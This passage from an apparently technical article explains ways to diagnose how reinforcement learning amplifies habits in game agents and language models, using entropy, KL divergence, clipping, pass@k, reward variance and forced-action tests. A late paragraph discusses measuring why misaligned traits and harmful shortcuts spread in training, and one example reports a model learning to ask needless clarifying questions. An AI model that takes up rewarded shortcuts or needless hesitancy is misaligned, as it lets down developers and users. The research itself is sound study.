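Some of that change came from giving the agents fewer buttons to press and rewarding them directly for variety. The final agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half of their battles, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents trained without these measures. The action shares are therefore good evidence that the agents pressed A less and idled less, but weak evidence that they played better as a result.

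The entropy of action shares also depends on how finely one divides the actions. With three groups (movements, buttons and no-ops), the entropy falls from 1.07 to 0.80 nats after the changes, as though the agents had become less varied. If the four movement directions are counted separately and are equally common, it rises from 1.45 to 1.74 nats. The categories need to stay the same throughout a comparison and should separate actions whose differences matter to the task.

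Counting button presses can overstate how much an agent moves. In Pokémon Red, pressing a direction may only turn the character, and a second press is needed to take a step. Agents could spin on the spot until the researchers made each movement action press the button twice, and a log of button presses would have counted this spinning as movement. The researchers therefore also tracked how many different positions the agent visited.

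### Comparing shares in the same states

An action's overall share may change because the agent spends its time in different places. Suppose a robot goes forward 80% of the time in corridors and 20% of the time at doorways. If corridors increase from 50% to 90% of its experience, the share of forward moves rises from 50% to 74%, even though the robot behaves as before in both places.

With 0 for the cloned policy and 1 for the fine-tuned one, the change in an action's share has two parts:

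$$\bar\pi_1(a)-\bar\pi_0(a) = \sum_s d_0(s)\big[\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big] + \sum_s \big[d_1(s)-d_0(s)\big]\pi_1(a\mid s)$$

The left-hand sum is the change in behaviour within the clone's states, and the right-hand sum is the change that comes from visiting different states. A developer can measure the left-hand sum by saving states from the clone's play and running both networks on them. The saved states leave out those that only the fine-tuned policy reaches, so it helps to repeat the comparison on states from that policy's play.

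For language models, the equivalent is to measure a habit separately for each kind of task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large open-weight model, gives an example. Reflection AI trained a model on tasks in which a simulated user sometimes left out necessary information, so the model had to ask for it. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too.

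The overall rate of questions could not distinguish a dominant habit of asking from better behaviour, since some tasks required more questions. A rise in questions during conversations that needed no clarification would reveal the problem. Reflection AI penalised unneeded follow-up questions and requests for clarification, which made both less common. Checking the original tasks that required questions would show whether the penalty had also suppressed necessary ones.

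### Distance from the clone and clipped updates

KL divergence from the cloned policy measures how far training has moved the policy, but a habit can take over without much movement. In the four-state example, the one-action policy is 0.64 nats from the clone and the matching policy is 0.78 nats away. If a developer stopped training at 0.7 nats, it could produce the faulty one-action policy but not the better matching policy.

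Unlike the total divergence, its per-action terms show by their signs which actions gained probability and which lost it. In a state where action 2 is correct, the one-action policy's divergence from the clone includes +0.86 from action 1, which gained probability, and −0.04 from action 2, which lost it.

Many PPO programs also report the clipped fraction, which is the fraction of actions whose probability ratio left the permitted range. It measures how abruptly the policy changes within a batch, so a high value is a reasonable warning that updates are too large. However, it can be close to zero after either successful convergence or a collapse. Once an action has a probability of 97%, its ratio cannot rise above about 1.03, so it never reaches the usual upper limit of 1.2.

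Clipping can do harm even when the clipped fraction is low, because the few clipped actions may be the rare alternatives that the policy needs. Counting the rewarded actions that hit the upper clipping limit, grouped by their original probability, would show whether clipping is limiting increases in the probability of those alternatives.

### Success by task, pass@k and reward variance

An average success rate can stay the same while a policy gains one skill and loses another. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing demonstrations for software agents by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with supervised learning on sets of 10,000 demonstrations. For one set, a language model added constraints to the task descriptions. For another, it added constraints and then made the tasks harder.

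| Test | Constraints only | Constraints, then harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python projects | 24.3% | 17.3% |
| Terminal tasks of mixed difficulty | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Average | 14.6% | 14.8% |

The models have nearly equal averages but different strengths. The gap in bug fixing is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer choosing between them for reinforcement learning would be choosing between two different priors, a difference the averages don't show.

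Even models with equal scores on the same test can improve at different rates in later training. Reflection AI rewrote its demonstrations of reasoning in multi-turn chats to be shorter and less formulaic. The model trained on the new demonstrations started with the same score on its conversation tests as the old one, but improved much faster with an identical reinforcement-learning recipe. Less formulaic demonstrations may have left more alternatives for training to reinforce, although the shorter reasoning could have helped in other ways.

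When a policy can attempt the same problem repeatedly, pass@k shows whether it still finds alternatives. In the four-state example, the one-action policy and a completely random policy both succeed 25% of the time. With ten attempts in each state, the one-action policy succeeds at least once in 32% of cases and the random policy in 94%.

The random policy reaches 94% by guessing, so a high pass@k is not evidence of skill. With 1,000 attempts, even the one-action policy would almost certainly succeed in every state and have a perfect pass@k. A small fall in pass@64, such as the one Zhao and colleagues saw, is therefore easier to interpret alongside pass@k for smaller values of $k$ and results for individual problems.

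In GRPO, the variance of rewards within a group shows whether the current answers give training anything to compare, but not why the rewards are identical when they are. With eight attempts per group, the matching policy always produces identical rewards. The one-action policy does so in 89% of groups, with about 20% of all groups entirely correct and 69% entirely wrong. Counting these two kinds of group separately shows whether the policy is succeeding or stuck.

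Reward variance also depends on the grader. When Reflection AI's judge model scored each answer on its own, the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Comparing each answer with a fixed alternative worked better. Low variance may therefore come from a grader that barely distinguishes between varied answers. Two correct answers that use different methods also earn the same reward, so reward variance cannot detect the loss of one method.

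### Agents that reason before they act

Many language-model agents write out some reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, argue that the average entropy of all these tokens is a poor measure of exploration, because only the action affects the environment. They calculate *action entropy* from the action's own tokens:

$$H_{action} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s, a_{<j})\big)$$

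where $k$ is the number of tokens in the action and $a_{<j}$ stands for those already written. The separate measurement matters because actions are short. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a five-token action. If action entropy drops from 0.15 to 0.01 nats while the reasoning stays equally varied, the average over all 205 tokens falls by only 0.003. Worst-token entropy, which Aphale and Liu tracked for the first tokens of answers, avoids averaging but could still miss the action.

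Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Under GRPO, action entropy was generally lower when the model reasoned before acting than when it acted on the observation alone. They call this "exploration contraction".

An agent can explore through its reasoning, even when that reasoning fully determines its action. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two drawers holds a key, and its reasoning leads it to choose each drawer half the time. The action's entropy is zero once the reasoning is written, but 0.69 nats across repeated attempts from the same observation. Measuring the second entropy requires generating both the reasoning and the action several times from that observation and counting the resulting actions. The entropy of the model's actions without reasoning is not a substitute, because the model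 may choose differently after reasoning.

The effect of removing the reasoning seems to depend on the algorithm. Under GRPO, success rates rose by 2.7 to 10.8 percentage points for both model sizes in both environments. Under PPO, they fell by 1.3 to 3.2 points in three of the four cases and rose by 1.9 points in the other. The entropy curves come from GRPO, so they can't explain this difference.

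Zhang and Zhang's remedy is to have the agent act first and explain afterwards early in training, then return to reasoning first. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised success on ALFWorld from 73% to 83% for the smaller model and from 78% to 86% for the larger one. Adding an entropy term instead gave 78% and 82%. These gains support the idea that more varied actions help early in training, although explaining afterwards may also change what the model learns.

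### Tracing why an action became more common

Part of the pressure on a habit can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. In the three-action example, the exact gradient pushed each action by its probability times its advantage. For a language model, we can roughly estimate the push by treating each kind of behaviour as a single action and multiplying its share of the answers by the mean advantage of the answers that contain it. By this estimate, a behaviour that appears in 30% of answers and has a mean advantage of 0.2 gets the same push as one that appears in 6% and has a mean advantage of 1.

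To make this forecast, a developer would sample answers from the supervised model, sort them by behaviour and score them. This can identify a common, mediocre habit that is about to grow, but the forecast becomes less reliable as training changes each behaviour's share of the answers and its advantage. It also can't include behaviours missing from the samples.

The product leaves out the influence of other answers through shared weights. Huang and colleagues include it in their equation for how the probability of a single answer changes. The expected change is proportional to the answer's current probability and to a sum over all the answers the model might sample. Each term in the sum depends on the sampled answer's probability and advantage, and on how strongly an update on it carries over to the first answer. They compare this with replicator dynamics, equations biologists use to describe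 how competing traits spread in a population.

Updates from corridors strengthened the robot's habit of going forward at doorways, so someone who looked only at the rewards at doorways would wrongly expect the habit to shrink. A larger penalty at doorways might help, but so might training the network to distinguish doorways from corridors.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for questions of this kind. It quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they verified it empirically across several training pipelines and models.

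The main interest is in misaligned traits, which are tendencies that conflict with what developers intend. Much of the debate about why these traits spread relies on qualitative arguments, which researchers could test by measuring the pressures involved. Knowing which pressure is responsible could also help developers change the cause rather than only suppress the behaviour. But explaining why a trait spread doesn't show whether it was the best available choice, because training can reward both correct methods and harmful shortcuts until they become common.

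### Forcing the rarer action

The most direct test for harmful amplification is to make the policy take the action that it has nearly abandoned. In a game or simulator that can save its state, this takes four steps:

1. Save states in which the suspected habit has become more likely than it was in the cloned policy.
2. Restart from each state several times and force the dominant action once each time.
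3. Restart from the same states equally often and force a rarer action.
4. Let the policy continue normally after the forced action, and compare the returns.

For a rare action $r$ and a dominant action $d$, the comparison estimates

$$\Delta(s) = Q^\pi(s,r) - Q^\pi(s,d)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. A positive difference means that the policy would do better in that state by choosing the rare action. If training also made the dominant action more common there, it amplified a worse choice.

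Forcing the policy to take a rare action avoids the wait for it to be sampled. In the three-action example, when G's probability has fallen to 0.001, ordinary sampling needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of trying it at least once. A single forced trial of G shows that it earns 1, compared with 0.5 for S. More trials are needed when returns are noisy. If the dominant action succeeds 60% of the time and the rare one 75%, about 150 trials of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trials could be spread over many similar states.

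But the average change in reward is only reliable when the states are similar. If the one-action policy in the four-state example is forced to take action 2 in every state, its reward rises from 0 to 1 where action 2 is correct, falls from 1 to 0 where action 1 is correct, and stays at 0 in the other two states. The average change is zero, even though the original policy is wrong in three of the four states. Results therefore have to be broken down by state or type of state, and the test should include every plausible alternative action.

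The returns should also measure success at the real task. The Pokémon agents lost reward for repeated presses of A, so a comparison that included this penalty would favour other buttons by design. Comparing how often the agent leaves the house or wins the battle would avoid this bias.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the policy may be unable to continue well after the rare action. A robot that turns towards a distant room gains nothing if it immediately turns back or has lost the ability to search there. Forcing several actions in a row can prevent it from turning back. Letting the cloned policy take over after the forced action tests whether fine-tuning destroyed a skill that the clone had. If both continuations fail, only further training with more exploration can show whether the rare action is worth learning.

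A developer can make a language model use each method on the same problems by supplying the first words of its answer, as Shao and colleagues did with the sentence about using Python. These words should resemble something the model would write itself. Otherwise, unfamiliar wording may lower the score, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the abandoned method was worse.
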